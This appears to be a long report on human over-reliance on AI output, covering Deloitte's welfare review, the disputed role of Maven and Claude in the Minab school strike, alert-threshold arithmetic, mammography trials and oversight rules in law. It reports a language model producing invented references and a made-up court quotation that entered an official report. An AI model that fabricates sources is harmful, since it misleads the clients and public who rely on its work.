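Deloitte Australia charged Australia's employment department A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. That October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, had found up to 20 errors in it, including references to academic works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge spotted the first error because the report credited a colleague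 with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version of the report included a disclosure that the team had used a language model from Azure OpenAI. Both Deloitte and the department that accepted the report had a chance to catch the errors before publication. Deloitte said only that it had resolved the matter with its client, so it is unclear whether anyone at either organisation had looked up the references.

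The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that readers could not trust recommendations built on such a flawed method. The recommendations could still be sound, but a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to doubt the parts she can't check. Deloitte has not confirmed that AI produced the errors, and did not answer when the Associated Press asked. AI is the likely cause, because invented books and quotations are typical of language models.

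### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, reports at least 157 deaths, including 123 children. As of June, the United States had not formally admitted causing the deaths but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

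The school building had once been part of that base. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. According to press reports that Airwars collected, officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff select and plan targets. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours of the war. Maven also included Anthropic's language model, Claude, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped intelligence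 officers identify points of interest.

Several checks should have removed the school from the target list. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had written a note about changes at the site years earlier, but staff missed it and the military's systems did not share information. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The last check was human review before the strike, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target.

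In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators attributed the strike on an Iranian school to outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. A month later, Bloomberg reported that the review had been almost finished for months and would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

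Others dispute that AI was to blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake probably did not come from new technology and was more likely a common human error. Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021, before the military used AI to select targets on this scale. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but moved it into operations very quickly and left fewer chances to verify it.

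The middle position fits the public evidence best. An analyst working without AI from the same database would also have seen a military building. Over-reliance contributed only if the software replaced or shortened a check that would have found the school. Bloomberg's sources suggest this happened, but no published document yet confirms it. The rush of the first day may explain why nobody caught the error at the end, but it can't explain why the record had been wrong for about ten years.

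A large enough team could have checked all the targets. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, too fast for one person to review. But if comparing a target with a recent satellite image and a web search takes ten minutes, checking a thousand takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The ten minutes are an assumption, and some targets would take far longer. The school might not have, because Reuters found photographs of its pupils online and coloured walls that were visible from space by 2018.

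### How the cases compare

In all these cases, a simple check could have exposed the error. Looking up a court decision shows whether it exists, and a recent image of the Minab site would have shown a separate building with its own painted walls. In the medical experiments described earlier, by contrast, people often looked carefully at a difficult scan and still accepted the wrong advice. Explanations and confidence scores might help with a difficult scan, but they do little if nobody checks the source.

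Time pressure and volume varied more between cases. Both were extreme at Minab. An emergency court order also has to be written quickly, and a 237-page report contains many references to look up. But the Avianca lawyers had only a few cases to read, and they had more time once the other side objected.

Responsibility was clearest in court, where the lawyer who signs a filing answers for it. Deloitte repaid money, but the public does not know who was supposed to check the references. After the Minab strike, the intelligence agency, Central Command, political leaders and two software companies can each blame another. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. When several groups handle the same information, each may assume that another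 has verified it.

Outsiders (Avianca's lawyers, the state of Mississippi and an academic) found the errors in the documents because they had access to them and a reason to look. Nobody outside the military could inspect a secret target list before the missiles were launched, so the internal checks mattered far more.

### Limits of incident reports

The number of reported failures does not show how often AI use fails, because nobody counts the uses that go well. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 200 contain invented cases, then file 400,000 the next year and 400 do. The count has doubled, but the failure rate has fallen from 0.2% to 0.1%. The recent rise in entries in Charlotin's database could come from wider use of AI, more careless use, or judges and opponents who now know what to look for. Similarly, the death toll at Minab alone cannot show whether AI made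 mistaken strikes more or less common per target.

Incident reports also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Hicks notes that AI-written briefs may cite a real case for a point it does not support, or give up an argument the client needed. Such errors look like ordinary legal writing, so they probably reach the database less often than invented cases do. Under-reliance is even harder to see. If a lawyer ignores an AI tool's correct warning that a case has been overturned, she may lose, but few people would report this as an AI incident. Few would report harm that an unused tool might have prevented, either. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would help to protect civilians.

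Investigators usually infer over-reliance after they know the outcome. Experiments can compare people with and without the advice, but nobody can rerun the Minab strike without Maven. Databases can make such an inference look more certain than it is. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), a monitoring entry that AI wrote from press coverage, lists the school bombing among the results of Maven's recommendations. The AI Incident Database more cautiously labels the role of Palantir, Anthropic and the military as "alleged", but its entry is based on only two reports.

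Blaming the tool can suit the people involved. A lawyer misled by a chatbot looks less culpable than one who lied to a judge, and an official may prefer to blame software rather than a decision to cut staff or ignore a warning. But a software company has reason to blame its customer instead, and a military that wants more AI has reason to blame old data. Some people hide their use of AI altogether. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered invented cases in his filing before a hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern.

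Records made before anyone knew of the failure are therefore better evidence than later explanations. For Minab, these would include the system's logs, the analyst's note and the warnings to verify old intelligence. Until the Pentagon releases these records or its review, the public has to judge the role of AI largely from what unnamed officials have told reporters.

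## How a threshold is calculated

Many AI systems produce a number, such as a 12% chance that a patient will get worse or that a borrower will default. Someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. Penda defined its red and yellow alerts in words, but an organisation with a numeric score can calculate a starting point for the threshold.

### How many alerts are false

Suppose a hospital runs an AI system on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have a dangerous infection. The system flags 80% of the infected patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

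| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| **No alert** | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%. Staff have to answer about seven alerts to find one infection. The system wrongly flags only a tenth of uninfected patients, but they outnumber infected patients 49 to 1.

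On a ward where 20% of patients are infected, the same system would give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%. To work out its share of false alerts, a hospital therefore needs to know how common the condition is among its own patients, as well as the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

A higher threshold reduces false alerts but causes more missed cases. If the first hospital raised its threshold so that sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity rose to 97%, it would get 12 true alerts and 29 false ones. The positive predictive value would double to 29%, but missed infections would also double, from 4 to 8.

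Changing the threshold cannot fix a system that ranks patients badly. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) describes a commercial model for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that hundreds of hospitals had used. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it raised alerts in 18% of them and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, it scored the sepsis case higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

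### The formula for a cut-off

To choose a threshold, the hospital has to compare the benefit of a correct alert (B) with the cost of a false one (C). If a patient has probability p of being infected, an alert brings an average benefit of p × B and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal at the cut-off, p*. Solving for it gives

p* = C ÷ (B + C)

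If the benefit of a correct alert is 19 times the harm of a false one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Among 100 patients who each have a 5% risk, 5 alerts are correct and 95 are false, so the total benefit (5 × 19) equals the total harm (95 × 1). *The threshold model revisited* gives the classic medical version of this equation, which doctors use to decide how likely a disease must be before they treat it.

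B should include only the benefit an alert adds to ordinary care. If a nurse has already called the doctor, a correct alert adds no benefit. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life care* accounts for patients who would have received the right care without an alert, which lowers its estimate of the benefit.

The cut-off applies to the least likely case that still triggers an alert, which is easy to confuse with the average alert. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction for course withdrawal* reports how often alerts about students likely to drop out were correct. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

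| Students flagged | Correct among all alerts | Correct among the added alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Riskiest 10%** | 83% | 83% |
| **Riskiest 20%** | 67% | 50% |
| **Riskiest 30%** | 55% | 33% |

Suppose a college decides that contacting a student is worthwhile only if the chance of dropping out is at least 40%. If it flags 30% of students, only a third of the last 436 alerts are correct, so it should stop before sending them, even though 55% of all the alerts are correct.

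Some teams use a statistical shortcut called Youden's index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Among the 1,000 hospital patients, one percentage point of sensitivity is 0.2 patients and one point of specificity is 9.8. Weighting the two points equally therefore implicitly assumes that B is 49 times C, meaning that a correct alert does 49 times as much good as a false one does harm.

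### Why a busy unit needs a higher cut-off

The formula treats each alert as if it were the only one, but C rises with each further alert. The first false alert of a shift may give a nurse two minutes of paperwork. The tenth may take her away from a patient who needs her and make her more likely to dismiss the eleventh.

If B is 19 and C is 1, the cut-off is 5%. If the unit is so busy that a false alert does three times as much harm, C is 3 and the cut-off should be about 14%. A hospital that estimates C from a single alert on a quiet day will choose 5%, but the resulting alerts will raise C. How fast C rises is uncertain. The New York study described earlier linked extra reminders to lower acceptance but could not establish the cause.

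The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends considering the number of available staff and intensive-care beds when choosing the threshold. The palliative-care study similarly based its threshold on the share of patients for whom the hospital wanted alerts.

### Alert budgets

An alert budget starts from the number of alerts that staff can handle and works back to the cut-off. Martin-Loeches and Cai illustrate the method with a proposed AI score for intensive care, which would flag patients whose written notes and measurements disagree:

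1. A unit with 20 beds calculates the score six times a day for each patient, or 120 times in total.
2. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff receive six a day, or about 2,190 a year.
3. If 20% of those alerts are useful, roughly five of the six are not.
4. The unit decides that it will accept at most two alerts a day, and that at least one in three must be useful.
5. The alert rate can then be no higher than 2 ÷ 120, or about 1.7%, and the positive predictive value must be at least 33%.

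They propose that the clinical team agree on the budget before anyone trains the model, so that developers try to catch as many cases as possible within it, but they have not tested this. They say the numbers "are not recommendations", because the right budget depends on staffing, the urgency of the condition and whether an alert interrupts other work. Without that caveat, a limit of two alerts a day could become a rule of thumb with little evidence to support it, like the three-tool figure from the "brain fry" survey.

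A budget also removes some useful alerts, which the illustration doesn't account for. Six alerts a day at 20% include 1.2 useful ones, while two a day at 33% include 0.67, so the unit would lose almost half of its useful alerts, or about 195 a year. To act on as many useful alerts as before, staff would have to respond to the remaining useful ones 1.8 times as often. A smaller improvement in response might still justify the budget if the time saved on false alerts helped other patients.

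An alert rate of 1.7% produces an average of two alerts a day, but the daily number will vary. If alerts were independent, about one day in three would bring three or more. Real alerts probably cluster more, because one deteriorating patient can trigger several. The unit could block every alert after the second, but then a third patient in danger would go unflagged. It seems safer to treat the budget as an average and plan for days that exceed it.

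*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes how a hospital programme called PREDICT uses a less rigid method. PREDICT's developers show the clinical team how many alerts each of several thresholds would have produced on past data, along with the positive predictive value and sensitivity. The team then chooses a threshold it can work with. This lets clinicians see how many cases they would miss with fewer alerts.

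### Two cut-offs

An organisation can set two cut-offs so that the AI handles the clearest cases at both ends and people handle the rest. The earlier checking formula, p × d × L > c, gives both cut-offs.

In the earlier example, the loan officer's checks cost 2 and catch half of the AI's errors. If a default costs 100, checking an approval is worthwhile when the risk of default is above 4%. If turning away a good customer costs 20, checking a rejection is worthwhile when the chance of repayment is above 20%, which means a default risk below 80%. The AI could therefore approve applications with a default risk below 4%, reject those above 80%, and leave the rest to her.

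She would also get the hardest cases. In the student study, the model got 18.6% of all cases wrong. When it set aside the fifth it was least confident about, it got 14.3% of the rest wrong, which implies that it would have got about 36% of the set-aside cases wrong. A bank that halves the number of applications its staff review should therefore expect each remaining review to take longer.

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used cut-offs more cautiously, to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI, which gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, trial, describe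 the rules:

| AI score | Radiologists | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **1–7** | One | Score only |
| **8–9** | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| **10** | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| **Above 9.8 (the riskiest 1%)** | Two | As for 10, plus an instruction to recall the woman for tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm |

The AI never cleared a woman on its own. Radiologists saw its score from the start but had to read the mammogram before displaying the AI's marks, much as people in the experiments answered before seeing advice.

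Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44.2%. Most of the reduction came from requiring a second reader only for mammograms that scored 10, which were just 7.2% of the total. If about a fifth of mammograms had scored 8 or 9 and those had also required two readers, the reduction would have been roughly a third.

Screening with AI also found more cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. They also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. These were slightly less common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women). That difference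 could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%.

The higher detection rate came mainly from 76 extra cancers found at screening. Only about 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm. Encouragingly, the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, and the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive growth did not increase. But Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

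The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction, so they did not simply obey the AI. The number of false alarms was also almost the same with AI (772) as without it (765). It is harder to know whether a low score made a lone radiologist less careful. The researchers showed the scores partly to reduce unnecessary recalls of low-risk women, but a low score could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer. The rate of missed cancers does not suggest that this did much harm overall. But the trial tested the cut-offs, scores and marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

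Other screening programmes have divided the work differently. In a before-and-after study reported in AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases*, one radiologist read the mammograms that AI rated "likely normal" and two read the others. Workload and false alarms fell and detection rose, but without random assignment, other changes could have contributed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This design protects the radiologists' independent judgement but loses most of the time saving if both still read everything.

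### Coarsened scores for loan officers

A threshold can also determine how much of the AI's score a person sees. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years of experience on average. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions. They saw no AI score, the AI's exact estimate of the chance of repayment, or only whether that estimate was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

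The researchers calculated in advance that a threshold of 50 should work best. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether approval or rejection, so B and C were equal and the formula gives 50%.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| **No AI score** | 68% |
| **Exact score** | 70% |
| **Above or below 30** | 69% |
| **Above or below 50** | 74% |
| **Above or below 70** | 67% |

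The specialists decided better with less information because they gave too much weight to their own impressions. For example, a specialist who dislikes an application that the AI scores at 58 may see the score as weak support and reject the application. If she sees only "above 50", the score could be 60 or 90 as far as she knows, so the AI's support seems stronger and she approves the application. A cut-off of 70 would put the same application among the likely defaulters.

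Specialists who saw the cut-off of 50 also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. Yet when they could choose, 69 of the 149 wanted the exact score, 45 a cut-off and 35 no AI. Many would have set the cut-off above 50, which was a mistake under the experiment's rewards but could be right in a real bank. If a repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 900, the bank should approve only applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying.

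The result may not carry over to other work. The AI had all the information the specialists had, and following it every time would have given 82% correct decisions. The specialists' main problem was therefore under-reliance, and coarsening helped by making them follow the AI more often. Following it more often could do harm where the AI is less accurate, or where the officer has met the applicant and learned something new. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which coarsening did not improve on the full score. Those participants were online workers rather than specialists, but the conflicting results are a good reason to test coarsened scores locally before adopting them.

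### What makes a threshold fail

A threshold that works well can fail when the mix of cases changes. If infections in the first example fell from 2% of patients to 0.5%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the system would give 4 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The positive predictive value would drop from 14% to 4%. Boyce and Prybutok (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection and Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, note that the frequency of flare-ups of the disease changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, so models trained on earlier data needed recalibration.

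The formula also assumes that the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of patients with a score of 5% have the condition. If only 2% do, an alert at that score has an average benefit of 0.38 and an average harm of 0.98 (with B at 19 and C at 1), so it does more harm than good. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* compared several models at a cut-off of 50%. One raised alerts for 7% to 8% of the patients who did not develop a kidney injury, and another for more than 98%. Adjusting the scores afterwards made them much more accurate as probabilities, without retraining the models.

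Software updates can also change what a score means. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms through the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial and through a newer one. The share of mammograms scoring 10 barely changed (10.1% and 10.7%). The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but also to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%.

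Individual women's scores can also change while the totals stay similar. Of 200 cancers that appeared after a clear screening or a false alarm, 90 had scored 10 with the old version and 89 with the new one, but 24 had dropped below 10 and 23 had risen to it. Under the Swedish rules, the update would have removed the second reader for the 24 and added one for the 23.

Even the same version can produce a different spread of scores elsewhere. The old version gave 10.1% of mammograms in Norway a score of 10, but only 7.2% in the Swedish trial. Its developers had designed each score to cover about a tenth of mammograms. The Swedish trial included younger women and used a different make of mammography machine, and either could explain the gap. Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that a model trained on doctors' notes may give misleading scores once AI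 starts writing the notes, even if the patients are the same.

People may also disagree about B and C. A doctor who thinks a correct alert is worth 49 false ones would set the threshold at 2%, while a nurse who has to answer the alerts might say nine and set it at 10%. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* sets no threshold for its hospital models because the choice involves clinical, practical and ethical judgements. The formula cannot settle such a disagreement, but it can show what a threshold implies. A hospital that sends alerts at 10% is acting as if one correct alert were worth nine false ones, and its staff and patients can then debate that number.

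## What laws and professional rules ask of organisations

After choosing a threshold for sending cases to people, an organisation still has to decide who will review them and how long each review may take. Laws and professional rules restrict some of these choices. Most existing rules limit which decisions AI may inform or specify who must review its output, and they rarely give numbers. Rules can also govern whether the person or the AI judges first, how much output reaches a person, and how much work staff do without AI.

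### The EU AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it in their work, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

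Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponed requirements include the rules on human oversight, which as of December 2026 are law but do not yet apply.

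Some organisations may never have to comply with these requirements. If a private bank starts using a credit-scoring system before 2 December 2027, the requirements will cover that system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

The Act already imposes a weaker duty on "AI literacy". It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough of it. Since the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), providers and deployers have only had to take measures to support it. A bank could probably comply by offering a short course, even if its loan officers caught no more errors afterwards.

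### Which decisions AI may inform

EU law rarely stops organisations from using AI to inform a decision, but it sometimes forbids decisions based on AI alone. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, police may use AI to identify a suspect in recorded footage, but they may not take a decision based solely on the match if it would harm the person's legal position.

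EU data-protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including decisions about loans. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The court did not say how often a lender has to follow scores to meet this test. Following them often may also be appropriate if they are usually right.

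In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software if it counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. Software that analyses medical images does not meet the first, so the AI tools for mammography and colonoscopy described earlier are devices. The fourth requires that the software let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

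The FDA explains in guidance issued on 29 January 2026 that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time for that review. Hospitals may still use such software, but the agency will oversee it as a device. The guidance interprets a binding law but is not itself binding.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "time critical". In the agency's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant may not be. A developer cannot tell from these examples whether software that predicts events a week ahead is a device.

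The FDA also argues that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. That claim is less certain than the guidance suggests, because the experiments on time pressure described earlier had conflicting results. But the rule doesn't depend on the claim, because a doctor with ten seconds to decide can't review much, whether or not urgency makes her more biased.

### Who has to review

*Article 14* of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

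Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but making users aware of one is a weak safeguard. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled even physicians whose training had covered how to evaluate a chatbot critically. A provider might also argue that a warning in the manual is enough to make users aware.

Article 26 requires more of the employer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not list time for oversight as a separate requirement, though it may count as support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

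Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank counts as having met its monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the Act therefore adds no separate requirement for a bank to track how its credit-scoring system performs in use.

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary, stresses that the two checks must be independent, so it is not enough for a second person to countersign the first one's decision.

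Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of false matches. One reviewer would let through 20 in every 100. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, only 4 would get past both. If the second just signed what the first had approved, all 20 would still get through. The figure for two separate reviewers is probably between 4 and 20, because both are likely to mistake a close resemblance for a match. The law also allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

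Lawyers had a binding duty to check their work long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it is based on an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". The judge in the Avianca case penalised the lawyers under this rule. The American Bar Association's advisory Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI and calls for "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". Under guidance first issued in 2023, judges in England and Wales should check information from AI before relying on it, and they remain personally responsible for material produced in their name.

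These legal rules make clear who is responsible, but not how much checking is enough. This hardly matters for citations, since a lawyer can look up every case. An appropriate check is harder to define when an AI-written brief may have left out the client's best argument.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) is voluntary guidance for US hospitals from the Joint Commission, which accredits many of them, and the Coalition for Health AI. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*, the guidance recommends that hospitals set policies, test tools locally before using them and monitor them continuously, as their resources allow. A summary in the medical journal JAMA, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), also lists training suited to each person's role among the recommendations.

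The Joint Commission now also offers hospitals a voluntary certificate that covers governance, monitoring and training but does not certify any AI product, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission releases voluntary responsible use AI healthcare certification*. A certified hospital could therefore still have a tool that its doctors trust too much.

### Order, amount of output and practice without AI

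None of these rules requires a person to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. The two reviewers of a face match must work separately, but both may start from the AI's match. The FDA's "independent review" likewise lets a doctor read the recommendation first and examine the reasons afterwards. Regulators have good reason not to require people to decide first everywhere, since it takes much longer and experiments on it have had mixed results.

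The FDA's guidance is the most direct about the amount of output. It recommends that developers present the basis for a recommendation in a way that "avoids information overload", with the most relevant information first and further detail available on request. But it also recommends that they provide a lot of information, including the intended patients, the data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the individual patient's data. Some of this can go in the labelling, which a doctor might read once, but the details about the patient add to what she has to read every time she uses the software.

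Software that lists treatment options can meet the third criterion, but software that gives one specific instruction does not. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A list makes a doctor less likely to treat the output as an order, but it also gives her more to read and rule out. The guidance sets no maximum number of options or alerts.

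Laws and professional rules give the least attention to practice without AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published an AI curriculum for its field, though it is not law. Pedersen and colleagues, who ran the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, describe the curriculum's aim as the safe and effective use of AI and link it to unresolved questions about how doctors and AI interact. Their trial admitted only doctors who had performed at least 100 colonoscopies, and a society could set a similar minimum for trainees before they start using AI.

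A quota for experienced doctors would be harder to justify. Suppose an endoscopist performs 500 colonoscopies a year and has to do 100 of them without AI. If AI raises her detection rate by 8 percentage points, as in typical randomised trials, she would find adenomas in about 8 fewer of those 100 patients. The quota would be justified only if it prevented a loss of skill that outweighed these missed detections, and the conflicting studies on deskilling don't show whether it would. Practising on recorded videos would avoid the missed detections, but might not preserve the same skill.

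### A detailed checklist

Voluntary frameworks go into more detail than the laws. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, present a training course with 119 possible measures, which trainees select and adapt to a particular system. Eight of them come under the heading "Limit Over-reliance and Deskilling":

- The organisation defines when staff should question, verify or add to the AI's output.
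- The system detects signs of excessive psychological or emotional dependence and responds to them.
- The system requires a person to take part in high-impact decisions.
- The organisation discourages staff from treating output as infallible.
- The interface discourages hasty approval.
- The system does not penalise users for rejecting or questioning its suggestions.
- The organisation trains staff in what both AI and people can and can't do.
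- The organisation periodically reassesses how people rely on the system.

These eight measures are more useful than a general call for awareness, because a manager can check, for example, whether the interface has a default "approve" button. But none includes a number, so "periodically" could mean every month or every five years. Despite the heading, none involves staff practising without AI.

The list is also one-sided, because its first six measures guard against accepting too much AI advice and none of them mentions the danger of rejecting correct advice. Article 14 has the same gap. Clinicians at Penda's clinics ignored a great deal of sound advice, so following the list closely there could make care worse.

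The measure on penalties is aimed at the software, but in the laboratory experiment on bonuses, managers penalised people for overruling the AI. To cover such penalties, an employer would need to extend the measure to pay and performance reviews.

Long checklists can overload people too. Prégent and Grinbaum leave the measures out of their beginners' course because working through them would strain participants' concentration. More advanced participants often wanted to adopt dozens of measures, so the trainers usually limit them to eight. The pilot sessions had 432 participants, but the researchers did not measure what they learned. There is no evidence yet that the course reduces over-reliance.

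### Numbers and "appropriate" levels

Of the six documents below, only the AI Act gives a number that directly limits how people use AI output, and that number applies to one kind of system.

| Document | Binding? | Number limiting reliance or overload |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Yes, once they apply in 2027 and 2028 | Two reviewers, for remote biometric identification |
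| **FDA guidance on decision support** | No | None |
| **Rule 11 for US federal courts** | Yes | None |
| **American Bar Association opinion** | No | None |
| **Guidance for judges in England and Wales** | No | None |
| **Prégent and Grinbaum's eight measures** | No | None |

The AI Act also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but this applies to records rather than decisions. None of the six caps the number of alerts, sets a minimum review time or requires a quota of work without AI. They call for awareness, "necessary" competence, or checking that is "reasonable" or "appropriate".

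There are good reasons for this vagueness. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and no single number would suit both an intensive-care unit and a recruitment agency. A five-minute minimum review time would waste time on easy cases, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving a case open on screen without reading it. The evidence for any universal limit is also thin, including the evidence for the "three-tool" figure from the brain fry survey.

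A regulator could require each organisation to set its own number of cases per reviewer. A bank, for example, could have to record how many applications each loan officer reviews in a shift and explain why that leaves enough time. An inspector could then compare the explanation with the logs. The European Commission has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, which may give more specific advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

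### Whether required review works

Critics argue that a required review easily becomes a formality. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) call it "decision substitution" when clinicians under pressure to see more patients adopt a tool's recommendations with little or no assessment. They argue that if nobody could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, the software is in effect making the decision, even if the vendor sells it as decision support.

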